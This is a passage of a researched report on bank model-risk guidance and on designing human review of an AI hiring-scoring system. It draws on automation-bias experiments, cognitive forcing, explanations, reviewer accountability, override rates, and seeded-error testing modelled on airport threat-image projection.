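The case for flexibility is that the old guidance had become a paperwork exercise. Davis Polk (2026), another law firm, reports that many people considered it too prescriptive and unclear in key areas. Suppose a bank has 200 models and its validators have 400 working days a year. If they divide their time equally, each model gets two days. If they spend 15 days on each of the 20 most important models, they still have about half a day for each of the others. The second plan is better if the bank has chosen the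 right 20, but managers may prefer to classify a profitable model as unimportant.

Regulators have made a similar argument about suppliers. Mondaq's *US Federal Banking Agencies Propose Revised Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) reports that in September 2026 they proposed replacing their 2023 guidance on third-party risk, which they thought had turned into a set of "de facto checklists". The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance* (2026) reports that the replacement would also not be enforceable in itself. Each bank would then largely decide for itself how hard to press its vendors for evidence.

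Dropping the analysis of overrides seems like a loss. Under the 2011 guidance, a bank that found its staff often overruled a model, or consistently improved the model's results by doing so, was supposed to consider whether the model needed revision. This gave the bank a reason to compare human decisions with the model's. The new guidance doesn't prevent that comparison, but a bank that follows only the new text could easily forget to make it.

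### Generative AI and the missing consultation

The regulators excluded generative and agentic AI from the guidance because they consider it "novel and rapidly evolving", but banks still have to control it through their general risk management. If a vendor replaced a conventional credit-scoring model with one built on a large language model, the system would be harder to explain and could also fall outside the guidance.

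The American Banker column agrees that the old rules fitted language models badly, but objects to removing them without a replacement. It warns particularly about AI agents that pass work to one another, because one agent's mistake becomes the next one's input. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, also stresses that banks must still address the risks. State attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies, according to Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*.

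In April the agencies planned to ask the public "in the near future" about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). They don't appear to have done so by 13 November, as the OCC's *2026 bulletins* (2026) lists no such request, although they could have published one elsewhere. The FDIC did ask for comments on how it examines banks' information technology, and mentioned agentic AI, but the consultation was mainly about technology and cybersecurity risks, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*.

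By June, without waiting for a consultation, examiners were asking banks how they used AI in areas such as lending, what they knew about their vendors and whether they could shut systems down, according to unnamed sources in CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that in September the umbrella group for state regulators, whose members supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions and risk tiers that examiners may use.

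The OCC's November framework fills part of the gap. It suggests clear limits on what a system may do, testing that keeps up with changes, and ways to suspend an agent. National Law Review reports that it also warns against nominal approval, where the reviewer does little more than click a button. But the framework creates no new requirements, and National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* (2026) notes that the OCC doesn't intend it as a self-assessment that banks must complete. A bank can therefore learn what an examiner is likely to ask about a language model, but not what answer would be sufficient.

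### Other frameworks, and whether they work

Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority has its own model risk principles, SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024 for banks that use internal models to calculate their capital requirements. They cover much the same steps but put more weight on independent validation, and the Authority expects each bank to make a named senior manager responsible for the whole process. The principles have no general exclusion for generative AI.

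Organisations outside banking can use the AI Risk Management Framework, which the US standards agency NIST published in 2023. The framework is voluntary and groups the work into four functions called govern, map, measure and manage. ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, and outside auditors can certify that the organisation meets them. If the scoring system's vendor had this certificate, the hiring company would know that an auditor had examined the vendor's management process. The company would still have to test whether the scores were right for its own jobs and applicants.

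It is hard to measure whether such programmes reduce failures. US regulators issued the 2011 guidance to large banks at the same time, leaving no obvious group of similar banks for comparison. When a validator stops a bad model, the public rarely hears about it. According to the American Banker column, poor model governance contributed to the losses of 2008. This may well be true, but it doesn't show how many losses the later guidance prevented. JPMorgan had a formal review process and still made its loss a year after that guidance, so such a process alone is not enough to prevent failures.

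The individual tests have a more direct justification, because a company can see their results. If 400 expert reviews show that the system wrongly rejects one ethnic group far more often than others, the company has learned of a fault that its accuracy figure and override rate did not show. The company could also record which faults its validators found before applicants or recruiters did. After a year or two, that record would give the board some evidence of whether the checking was worth its cost.

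## Designing case review so that people catch errors

Even a well-tested scoring system will sometimes reject the wrong person, and the company relies on its recruiters to notice. How the company arranges the review partly determines whether they do. It could ask recruiters to judge each applicant before seeing the score, explain the score to them, or give them fewer cases and more time. Researchers have tested most of these remedies, and some that sound sensible have had little effect.

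### Whether a reviewer adds anything

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. In nearly all of them, a person received advice from an AI and then made the final decision. The analysis expressed each result as Hedges' $g$, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the individual scores. People with AI help did much better than people alone ($g = 0.64$), but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better ($g = -0.23$).

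When people were better than the AI at a task, the two together outperformed either alone ($g = 0.46$). When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own ($g = -0.54$). In one set of experiments, an AI system identified fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, people alone scored 55%, and people with the AI's advice scored 69%. On a bird identification task, the AI was also right 73% of the time, but people alone scored 81% and the combination scored 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to distrust the AI's advice.

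Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated their 2024 analysis for generative AI, with almost entirely different studies, and found a similar pattern. They report 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI help again did better than people alone ($g = 0.53$). In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, the combination again did worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone ($g = -0.35$). *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall gain or loss when it included only studies from 2022 and 2023, which had given some reason to hope that the problem was fading.

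AI agents found the papers for this newer analysis and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so some numbers may be wrong. The comparison with the better performer is also a little too strict, because when people and AI are about equally good, luck helps decide which scores higher in an experiment, and the analysis uses that higher score as its standard.

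If the hiring company's system is more accurate than its recruiters, these results suggest that letting recruiters overrule any of its decisions will make the average decision slightly worse. But a wrong rejection matters more to the company than a wasted interview, and someone has to notice if the system breaks. So it can still be worth having recruiters review decisions, provided they intervene mostly when they know something the system doesn't.

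A simulation with 13 Spanish family doctors shows that AI help can improve results overall and still mislead people. The doctors interviewed 260 simulated patients with difficult conditions, with or without an AI assistant's suggestions on the screen (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*). They included the right diagnosis among their top three 75% of the time with the assistant and 62% without it. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, 56% of the doctors' leading diagnoses matched it.

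The assistant didn't cause all of those mistakes. It also ran in the background during the consultations without AI help, and doctors who couldn't see its output reached the same wrong diagnosis 39% of the time. The 17-point difference could be due to chance ($p = 0.09$). At least one author listed the company that makes the assistant as an affiliation.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

A recruiter who has to record her own judgment before seeing the system's score has at least considered the evidence, and a score that contradicts her judgment should prompt a second look. This requirement is a form of cognitive forcing, which makes reviewers think before they can accept advice.

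The best-known evidence for cognitive forcing comes from Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed 199 online workers pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something similar but healthier. A simulated AI system made suggestions and explained them, but on a quarter of the questions it picked the wrong ingredient to replace. Some participants saw the suggestion immediately. Others had to answer first, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds. The table shows how often participants chose the right ingredient to remove.

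| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |

The three forcing methods more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, but people without AI still did far better on those questions. The methods did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first is better than a simple delay. Participants who trusted or liked the system more did worse when it was wrong. A company that chose a review screen based on recruiters' preferences could therefore end up with a bad one.

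Forcing barely changed overall accuracy, so its gains when the AI was wrong must have been offset by losses when the AI was right. The figures imply that participants scored about five points lower with forcing on those questions (roughly 67% instead of 72%), though this estimate is rough and the difference may be chance. If the same gains and losses applied to a system that is right 97% of the time, forcing would raise accuracy by 19 points on the 3% of decisions with wrong advice and lower it by five points on the other 97%. Overall accuracy would fall by more than four points.

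Experienced professionals might benefit more, since their own first judgment is more reliable. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested this with 48 participants whom they describe as physicians: 18 final-year medical students, 19 doctors still in specialist training, and 11 more experienced doctors.

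The participants listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified each one as normal or abnormal, with advice from what they believed was a working AI system. The researchers told them it had been 96% accurate in earlier tests, then made it fail in stages. Its advice was right for nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the next ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the screen also showed the sound wave from a different recording, as an extra sign that something had gone wrong.

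Schlicker and colleagues randomly assigned half of the participants to see the advice before they heard each recording. The other half listened, answered and rated their confidence before seeing the advice. They could then listen again and change their answer. The researchers had predicted that answering first would help people overrule wrong advice.

People who answered before seeing the advice were not significantly more or less accurate overall than people who saw the advice first. Across both groups, accuracy fell from 81% on the first ten recordings to 58% on the last ten. On the last ten, where the advice was always wrong, people who saw the advice first were right 65% of the time, compared with 52% for those who answered first. Because there were only two possible answers, these figures are also the rates at which people detected the wrong advice, and guessing would have produced 50%.

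The experiment is much stronger evidence that answering first isn't a dependable safeguard than that it did harm. The change in the gap between the groups over the four stages was statistically significant ($p = 0.037$), but the 13-point difference on the last ten recordings has a margin of error of about 14 points, so it doesn't prove harm. With 24 people in each group, a modest benefit in ordinary use is also possible.

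Participants' initial answers stayed about equally accurate throughout, and once the system began to fail, they were more accurate than the answers people gave after seeing the advice. So some participants recorded the right answer and then changed it after seeing the advice. Their confidence in their initial answers had dropped by the third set of recordings, but their trust in the system did not drop significantly until the fourth. Only six of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards that the system had become less reliable, and only 18 said so when the researchers asked directly.

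One possible explanation is that the advice worked like feedback. If a participant answered "normal" and then saw "abnormal" from a system that was supposedly 96% accurate, she had reason to think she had made a mistake. After several such disagreements, she might conclude that she was bad at the task. Participants who saw the advice first had not yet given an answer that it could contradict.

Differences between the meal and heart-sound experiments could explain their results. The most important is probably how easy it was to recognise an error. In the meal experiment, the system's errors came from overlooking an ingredient that participants could see in the photograph, and the screen listed the ingredients it had recognised. A heart murmur is much harder to be sure of, and the heart-sound system gave no reasons. Online workers in the meal experiment's comparison group could also accept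 a suggestion without really looking at the meal, whereas participants who saw the heart-sound advice first still had to play the recording and classify it. Forcing people to answer first therefore added less thought to the heart-sound task.

Results elsewhere are mixed too. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment with 373 participants in which three kinds of forcing failed to reduce bias from AI advice in decisions about whether psychiatric patients would become violent, particularly among participants who don't enjoy mentally demanding tasks. Nobody can check a prediction of violence on the spot, and the same is true of a prediction about whether an applicant will do a job well.

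For the hiring company, these experiments suggest that recording the recruiter's first judgment isn't enough if she can then quietly replace it with the system's. The company could instead send the application to a colleague whenever her first judgment conflicts with the system's. If the recruiter is right 90% of the time, the system is right 97% of the time and their mistakes are independent, they will disagree on about 1,240 applications a month. The experiments didn't test this arrangement, and it requires someone to read every application before seeing its score.

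### When explanations help

Showing a recruiter the reasons for a score may not help her tell whether it is right. Explanations often fail to help people catch errors, and sometimes make them more likely to accept wrong advice. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps with a decision only if it lets the person verify the answer.

In their clearest example, an AI system classifies a maze as solvable. Without an explanation, the only way to check this is to solve the maze. If the system also draws the route, anyone can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. By contrast, suppose a system predicts that a defendant will reoffend and lists age and previous arrests as the factors that counted most. The list describes how the system reached its prediction, but the judge still can't tell whether the prediction is true.

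Fok and Weld compared 29 results from earlier research. In five, the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In the other 24, the explanation did not let people verify the answer. In 21 of those, the pair did not outperform both the person alone and the AI alone. In the remaining three, the pair did no better than it would have if the person had seen only the AI's answer and its confidence. However, Fok and Weld judged for themselves which explanations were verifiable, and they could have known the results when they did so.

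Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested the idea directly. Participants had to find which of four exits a maze led to, with help from a simulated AI system that was right 80% of the time. When it was wrong, its suggested route went through a wall.

In the first experiment, 340 people worked on small, medium or large mazes, and half of them saw the system's route as a highlighted line. The line made no clear difference on small and medium mazes. The small ones were easy enough to solve that people could spot an error without it. On the large mazes, which were slow to solve alone, people who saw the line accepted significantly fewer wrong answers.

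The same route didn't help when the researchers wrote it out as a list of directions ("left, up, right, up"). Participants had to trace the list through the maze step by step, which was hardly easier than solving it, and they accepted about as many wrong answers as people who got no explanation. The highlighted and written explanations contained the same information, so the difference must come from the work needed to use it. In a small follow-up, the highlighted line turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer.

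This fits the earlier models of rational deference. A reviewer has reason to check a result when

$$c < qv$$

where $c$ is what checking costs her, $q$ is the chance that the result is wrong, and $v$ is what correcting an error is worth to her. (This assumes that checking always reveals the truth.) If 3% of results are wrong and correcting an error is worth $10 to a recruiter, checking is worth 30 cents to her. At $40 an hour, that pays for 27 seconds. A three-minute reading costs $2, so she won't do it for her own benefit, but she might follow an explanation that takes 20 seconds to check.

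An explanation could help recruiters catch some errors. Suppose a nurse receives a low score, and the screen shows that the system found no nursing licence and links to the part of the application where licences belong. A recruiter who sees the licence there can catch the mistake in seconds. But if the explanation is "relevant experience: low", she has to read the whole application and decide what counts as relevant. Even in the licence example, she can only verify a fact about the applicant, and still can't verify a prediction about how well the nurse would work.

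An explanation that people can't easily check may still persuade them. Fok and Weld cite studies in which simply providing an explanation increased trust, in one case regardless of its quality. A reviewer sees confirmation in an explanation that matches what she already believes, and may find it easier to explain away one that doesn't. A recruiter who is already suspicious of career breaks will find "gap in employment" a satisfying reason for a low score, and she may stop reading sooner than if she had seen no reason.

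Such persuasion can improve average results when the system is better than the person, because people accept more of its advice and most of it is right. This might explain why Vaccaro and colleagues' 2026 analysis found that people gained more from AI when it gave explanations, whereas their 2024 analysis found no significant effect. A manager who sees accuracy rise after adding explanations can't conclude that recruiters have become better at catching errors, because they may have become worse at it.

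### Confidence, warnings and training

A system can also show a confidence level for each result, which shows the reviewer where $q$ in the condition above is high. If the scoring system marked 500 applications as uncertain and 100 of them had wrong results, she would find an error in one in five instead of one in 33.

Experiments so far give little support for simply showing people a confidence figure. In the 2024 analysis, doing so made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. Buçinca and colleagues gave some participants a message with the AI's confidence whenever it was uncertain, but they did not perform significantly differently from people who saw only the suggestion and explanation. Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, cite more encouraging work, in which uncertainty cues made people's trust better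 match the system's reliability.

Screen design also cannot stop reviewers who concentrate on uncertain results from missing errors that the system makes with high confidence. For example, a system that has learned from past decisions to reject people with career breaks may assign high confidence to those rejections because the pattern in its data was so consistent.

A general warning, like the one Skitka's students received, has a similar weakness. A recruiter who learns that the system is wrong 3% of the time still doesn't know which decisions are wrong, and each check takes as long as before. The warning could even lead her to check less if she had expected more errors. A specific warning should be more useful. Recruiters who know that the system often misreads foreign degrees can look carefully at the few hundred applications that list one.

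Training in the task itself seems to help more than training about AI. Sánchez gives figures for the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which the simulated AI was right for the first ten images and wrong for 12 of the next 40. When its advice was right, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists were right 20% of the time, moderately experienced ones 25% and very experienced ones 46%. The very experienced radiologists therefore caught the AI's errors more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but still missed over half of them.

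Leroy and colleagues report an even larger gap between trainees and fully trained clinicians who used an AI tool to help diagnose autism in children. When the tool was wrong, the trainees were right 0% of the time and the trained clinicians 67%. Judging from the percentages in the paper, however, these figures come from only ten decisions, in which the trainees got none of four right and the trained clinicians got four of six. The result agrees with the mammogram study but adds little evidence because the sample is so small.

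This suggests that the hiring company should assign applications to recruiters who have experience in the relevant field. A recruiter who has spent years hiring engineers is more likely to notice an absurd score for an engineer than a newcomer who has completed a course on AI. If the company assigns applications at random, it wastes some of that knowledge.

### Holding reviewers accountable

Making the reviewer answerable for her decisions raises $v$, the value she places on correcting an error. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, tested this with students doing a simulated flight task. Those who expected to have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors. The effect depends on what reviewers are accountable for. A recruiter who has to explain why she processed only 400 applications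 this month, but never why she accepted a particular score, has a reason to work faster but no added reason to check the scores.

Trying to make people accountable had less effect on professionals. In Mosier and colleagues' simulator study, it did not significantly change airline pilots' performance. But pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. This is a correlation, and careful people may simply feel more accountable. The pilots were probably already used to answering for their decisions, so the experimenters' instructions may have changed little.

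Money can have a similar effect. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that people accepted fewer wrong answers in the maze task when correct answers earned a larger bonus. Shaw and Nave's participants also followed fewer wrong answers when they received rewards and feedback.

Only one result in 33 is wrong, so correcting an error would have to be worth about $67 to the recruiter for her to find it worthwhile to spend three minutes reading every application. If she received only applications with a 15% chance of a wrong result, about $13 would be enough. Much weaker incentives are therefore sufficient if the company sends her cases that are more likely to contain errors.

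Holding reviewers accountable for accuracy is difficult in practice because someone has to know which decisions were accurate. Researchers know this in an experiment, but a hiring company doesn't unless it has experts recheck a sample or plants known errors among the real cases. Punishing every mistake could also backfire. A recruiter who has to defend each override, but can blame the system when she accepts a wrong score, is safest if she always agrees with the system.

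These calculations also assume that a reviewer who makes the effort will find the correct answer and act on it. Participants in the heart-sound study listened to every recording, and many still abandoned correct answers. For reviewers like them, a larger bonus might only increase the pressure to agree with a system they believe is 96% accurate.

### When the advice discriminates

A reviewer may also notice that advice is unfair but not correct it, or may share the bias behind it. The Joint Research Centre tested this in the experiment that the EDPS cites (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The participants, 1,411 professionals from Italy and Germany, made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a generic AI system that discriminated or one programmed to be fair.

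The professionals followed the fair system no more often than the generic one, and the generic system still caused discrimination, which suggests that human oversight did not correct it. The EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's unit for policy experiments, reports that decisions showed less gender bias with the fair system, but some bias remained. In an earlier account, the Lab (2024) reported that the overseers largely ignored the AI's advice.

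These findings are compatible, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose recruiters working alone would invite 56% of men and 50% of women, and their final decisions fall halfway between their own judgment and the system's.

| | Men invited | Women invited | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters alone | 56% | 50% | 6 points |
| Discriminatory system alone | 60% | 45% | 15 points |
| Recruiters with the discriminatory system | 58% | 47.5% | 10.5 points |
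| Fair system alone | 55% | 55% | 0 points |
| Recruiters with the fair system | 55.5% | 52.5% | 3 points |

The recruiters in this example treat both systems the same way. They narrow the discriminatory system's gap only because they are less biased than it is, and they introduce a gap into the fair system's results. To correct discrimination, they would have to recognise which recommendations were unfair, which is hard for anyone who sees one applicant at a time.

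Telling reviewers about possible bias in an AI's recommendations might help them decide more fairly. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, asked 48 people without relevant expertise to decide whether to grant prisoners parole. Each person made some decisions alone, some with an AI recommendation, and some with a recommendation and a chart showing how biased the AI might be against an ethnic group. People showed less bias by sex and ethnicity with the chart than when they decided alone, but the chart improved fairness only marginally compared with the recommendation by itself.

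Daish and colleagues balanced the AI's recommendations by design and generated the bias warnings at random, so much of the improvement may have come from following balanced advice. The result doesn't show that people with such a chart could correct a system that really discriminates. In the Joint Research Centre's results, too, the largest gain came from changing the system rather than relying on the person to correct it. The hiring company would probably protect more applicants by fixing the gap in its system's error rates than by warning recruiters about it.

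### Which cases a person should see

Most of the remedies so far change how people review cases. The company can also change which cases they review, or split the task so that the system and the recruiter each do what they do better. For instance, the system could check licences and qualifications while recruiters judge whether an applicant's experience is relevant.

The evidence for dividing the work is promising but limited. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis had assigned separate parts of the task to people and AI in advance, and their average gain could easily have been due to chance. In the 2026 analysis, some division of labour was associated with better results than people achieved alone ($p = 0.005$) and better results than the better of people or AI alone ($p = 0.031$). Vaccaro and colleagues warn that studies with a division of labour may have differed in other ways, so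 the association doesn't show that dividing the work caused the improvement.

The main reason to review only a selection of applications is their volume. Spending three minutes on each of the 10,000 applications takes 500 hours a month, the work of about three full-time recruiters. Spending 30 seconds on each takes 83 hours, about half of one recruiter's month. The company might describe either as "human review of every decision" in its policy.

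Reviewers dislike having to check every case in a hurry. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave small groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks for 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many participants tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They felt better about looking for the kinds of mistakes the AI was likely to make, or concentrating on borderline cases. Some also preferred answers that were easy and enjoyable to mark, which is a poor way to find errors. The researchers recorded how participants felt about these approaches, but not how many errors they caught.

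Suppose the hiring company has 83 hours for case review. As before, the system rejects 4,150 applications a month, 300 of them wrongly, and makes no other mistakes. Assume a recruiter catches 10% of the errors she sees if she spends 30 seconds on each case, and 60% if she spends three minutes. The last row uses the simple checklist from the earlier example, which disagreed with the system on 800 applications, including 120 of the wrong rejections. To keep the sum simple, that row counts all 800 as rejections.

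| How recruiters spend 83 hours | Applications read | Wrong rejections among them | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every application, 30 seconds each | 10,000 | 300 | 30 |
| A random selection, three minutes each | 1,667 | 50 | 30 |
| A random selection of rejections, three minutes each | 1,667 | 120 | 72 |
| The 800 disagreements, then random rejections, three minutes each | 1,667 | 167 | 100 |

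If the company picks applications at random, reading fewer of them properly catches no more errors than glancing at all of them. A three-minute reading takes six times as long as a 30-second glance and, in this example, is six times as likely to catch an error. If recruiters could catch 20% of errors in 30 seconds, glancing at everything would catch twice as many errors as reading a random selection. The last two rows do better because the company chooses applications that are more likely to contain an error. The company could also spread the 83 hours over all 4,150 rejections, at 72 seconds each, but recruiters would have to catch a third of the errors at that speed to match the last row.

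The detection rates are assumptions, and the company would have to measure its own. They probably also depend on which cases are selected for review. About one in seven of the disagreements is a wrong rejection, compared with one in 33 of all applications, so recruiters reviewing disagreements would see errors often enough to keep looking for them.

Having recruiters review only rejections also limits the harm they can do, because a wrong override then leads to a wasted interview rather than a candidate missing out on a job.

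Selective review has two drawbacks. The checklist shares some of the system's mistakes, so the company should always add some randomly chosen rejections to the review, even though each is less likely to be wrong. Recruiters also leave 2,483 rejections unread in the last row of the table, including 133 wrong ones. In the EU, those rejections would be solely automated decisions, which Article 22 of the GDPR restricts.

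The company could give recruiters enough time to read every rejection. Spending three minutes on each of the 4,150 rejections would take about 208 hours. Recruiters would then catch 180 of the 300 errors instead of 100. At $40 an hour, the extra time would cost about $5,000 a month, or $62 for each additional qualified applicant. Many companies would pay a recruitment agency far more than that for one good candidate.

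## Measuring whether oversight works

Whether extra review time is worth paying for depends on how many errors recruiters catch when they have it. The head of recruitment can measure this even though she can't follow how the system produces its scores. She needs some applications for which she knows the right answer, and a record of what her recruiters did with them.

### Why the override rate misleads

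The company's recruiters overrule 100 of the 10,000 results each month. Suppose experts recheck those 100 applications and find that recruiters corrected 60 errors and overturned 40 correct results. As before, the system makes 300 errors, all rejections of qualified people.

| | Recruiter overrules | Recruiter accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System wrong | 60 errors caught | 240 errors missed | 300 |
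| System right | 40 correct results spoiled | 9,660 correct results kept | 9,700 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The detection rate is 60 out of 300, or 20%, so 240 qualified people are still rejected. Reviewers also change 40 correct decisions to wrong ones, so the review lowers the number of wrong decisions only from 300 to 280. A manager couldn't work out the detection rate or the net effect from the 1% override rate alone.

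*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats monitoring an AI system as a signal detection task, in which a person looks for cues that something is wrong. Psychologists who study such tasks count correct alarms and false alarms separately, whereas the override rate combines them.

The override rate can also stay the same while the results get much worse. Suppose a new version of the system makes 600 errors a month and recruiters, now busier, catch only 10% of them. They still catch 60, and if they also wrongly override 40 correct results, as before, the override rate remains 1%. But the number of qualified people rejected has risen from 240 to 540.

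A target for overrides would probably make things worse. If the head of recruitment asked for a rate of 3%, her recruiters could comply by overruling another 200 results at random. On average, they would fix about five more errors and overturn 195 correct results.

The People Managing People article *Who Gets to Disagree With the Model?* suggests counting how often staff overruled a system in the past six months. A count of zero is a useful warning, but a higher count is hard to interpret. The article cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that scores the risk of repeated domestic violence. The audit found that police officers followed the system's recommendations 95% of the time, but that figure alone doesn't show whether they were right to do so.

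A log of overrides is still worth keeping if it includes the reasons. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, asks for one in its audit guidance *Human review*. Experts can recheck 100 overrides in about ten hours and tell the manager whether her recruiters overrule the right results, but the log doesn't show how many errors nobody overruled.

### Testing reviewers with seeded errors

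The company can measure the detection rate with seeded errors, which are results it knows to be wrong and places among real cases to test whether reviewers catch them. For example, it could take the old application of an employee who has done well, change the name and other identifying details, and attach a score of 31 with a recommendation to reject. A recruiter who accepts the recommendation has missed the error.

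Suppose the company plants 50 such errors in a month and recruiters catch 10. The measured detection rate is 20%, but with only 50 tests, luck matters a lot. The Wilson interval, a standard formula, gives a range of plausible true rates. If recruiters catch a share $\hat d$ of $n$ seeded errors, the ends of the range are

$$\frac{\hat d + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat d(1-\hat d)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

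where $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With $\hat d = 0.2$ and $n = 50$, the range is about 11% to 33%. If recruiters catch real errors at the same rate as seeded ones, they miss between about 200 and 266 of the month's 300.

To estimate the catch rate to within five percentage points, the company would need about 250 seeded errors, which would take five months. The test is also too small to judge individual recruiters. With 20 recruiters, each sees only two or three seeded errors a month. After a year, a recruiter who had caught six out of 30 could have a true catch rate anywhere from 10% to 37%.

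Finding real errors takes more work than planting them. About 7% of the system's rejections are wrong, so experts would have to read roughly 690 rejections to find 50 errors, which would take 69 hours at six minutes each.

But seeded errors are useful only if they resemble the system's real mistakes. An outstanding application with a terrible score is too easy to catch, and recruiters who spot it may still miss a good applicant with an unusual career. The best seeded errors are probably mistakes that experts found in earlier samples, with the details disguised. The ethnic group in the example accounts for 120 of the 300 wrong rejections, so about 20 of the 50 seeded errors should be rejections of its members. The kinds of mistake should also vary, because if all 50 were misread foreign degrees, the company would learn little about how recruiters treat career breaks.

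The test must not harm applicants. If the company lowered the scores of 50 real, qualified applicants and recruiters caught only 20% of the errors, 40 people would be rejected because of the test. Even a disguised copy of an old application can do harm if it takes an interview slot from a real applicant. The software should remove seeded applications as soon as the recruiter has decided, before anyone fills a slot or sends a letter. It should also keep them out of the data the vendor uses to improve the system.

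Recruiters should know that the company runs such tests, but not which applications they involve. The ICO's guidance similarly suggests "mystery shopping" exercises that give reviewers deliberately misleading information.

### What airports have learned from planted threats

Airports have tested security officers in this way for years. Some X-ray machines add pre-recorded images of guns or bombs to the images of real bags, and officers have to spot them. *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, describes how the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) uses the results. Local managers must check each officer's score every month, and officers who score below a target must take more training.

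Planted threats may also help people find real ones. People tend to miss things they rarely see, which is a problem for anyone looking for errors in a system that is usually right. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search screens full of letters for a rare T or O. In their fourth experiment, with 81 students, adding screens with planted targets raised the share of other targets that students found from 68.7% to 74.4%. False alarms remained very rare.

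The improvement was mostly limited to the letter that the researchers planted more often. In an earlier experiment, students got no better at finding a letter that never appeared among the planted targets. Recruiters who regularly see planted errors in the scoring of foreign degrees might therefore get better at catching those but still miss unfair scores for career breaks.

The company should also expect a smaller benefit than the students got. A quarter of the screens in the relevant part of the experiment contained a planted target, compared with one in 200 of the company's applications, and finding a letter on a screen is very different from judging an application. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection rates rose at airports that adopted the projection system, but the main reason for the company to plant errors is to measure detection.

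Airports have had trouble making the tests realistic. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 officers to rate 600 test images from a European airport. The officers considered 34% of the images unrealistic, for example because a gun lay in plain view on top of a purse. That share was 65% when the machine had projected the threat onto loose items in a tray and 8% when it had used a bag.

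Officers at that airport caught 88% of planted threats on average. Riz à Porta and colleagues think such figures probably overstate how many real threats officers would catch, because the unrealistic images are easier to spot. Comparisons between officers seem more reliable, since those who do better on planted threats also do better on a separate certification test. Similarly, a manager could trust a fall in her recruiters' detection rate more than the rate itself, provided the seeded errors stay equally hard to spot.

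Keeping the difficulty constant is hard. TSA replaces images that nearly every officer catches and reconsiders those that many miss, in case they are unrealistically hard. This keeps the tests useful for training, but the average score could then change because of the images as well as the officers. The hiring company could keep part of each test constant by reusing the same seeded errors, as long as recruiters didn't come to recognise them.

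Officers also seem to do better when they know a test is coming. TSA runs a separate programme in which people try to carry prohibited items through checkpoints. In 2015 it hired a contractor to repeat tests that local staff had run at 40 airports, and officers performed worse in the contractor's tests. TSA suspected that the local tests had not stayed secret. Some airports struggled to find testers the officers wouldn't recognise. The gap narrowed after TSA told local managers about the results.

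This suggests that someone outside the recruitment department should plant the errors, since the head of recruitment looks better if her staff catch them. An announced test week would mostly measure how recruiters work when they know they are being tested. If the tests run all year and recruiters check more carefully because any application might be a test, real applicants benefit too.

Missing results can also mislead. In 2013, nearly 14% of US airports submitted no data from the projected images, partly because of software problems and older machines that couldn't upload results automatically. If the airports that don't report also manage their tests badly, the national average will be too high. TSA had no process for regularly checking whether every airport had reported, and GAO found that TSA didn't analyse national trends in the data it did have.

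### How many real cases to check

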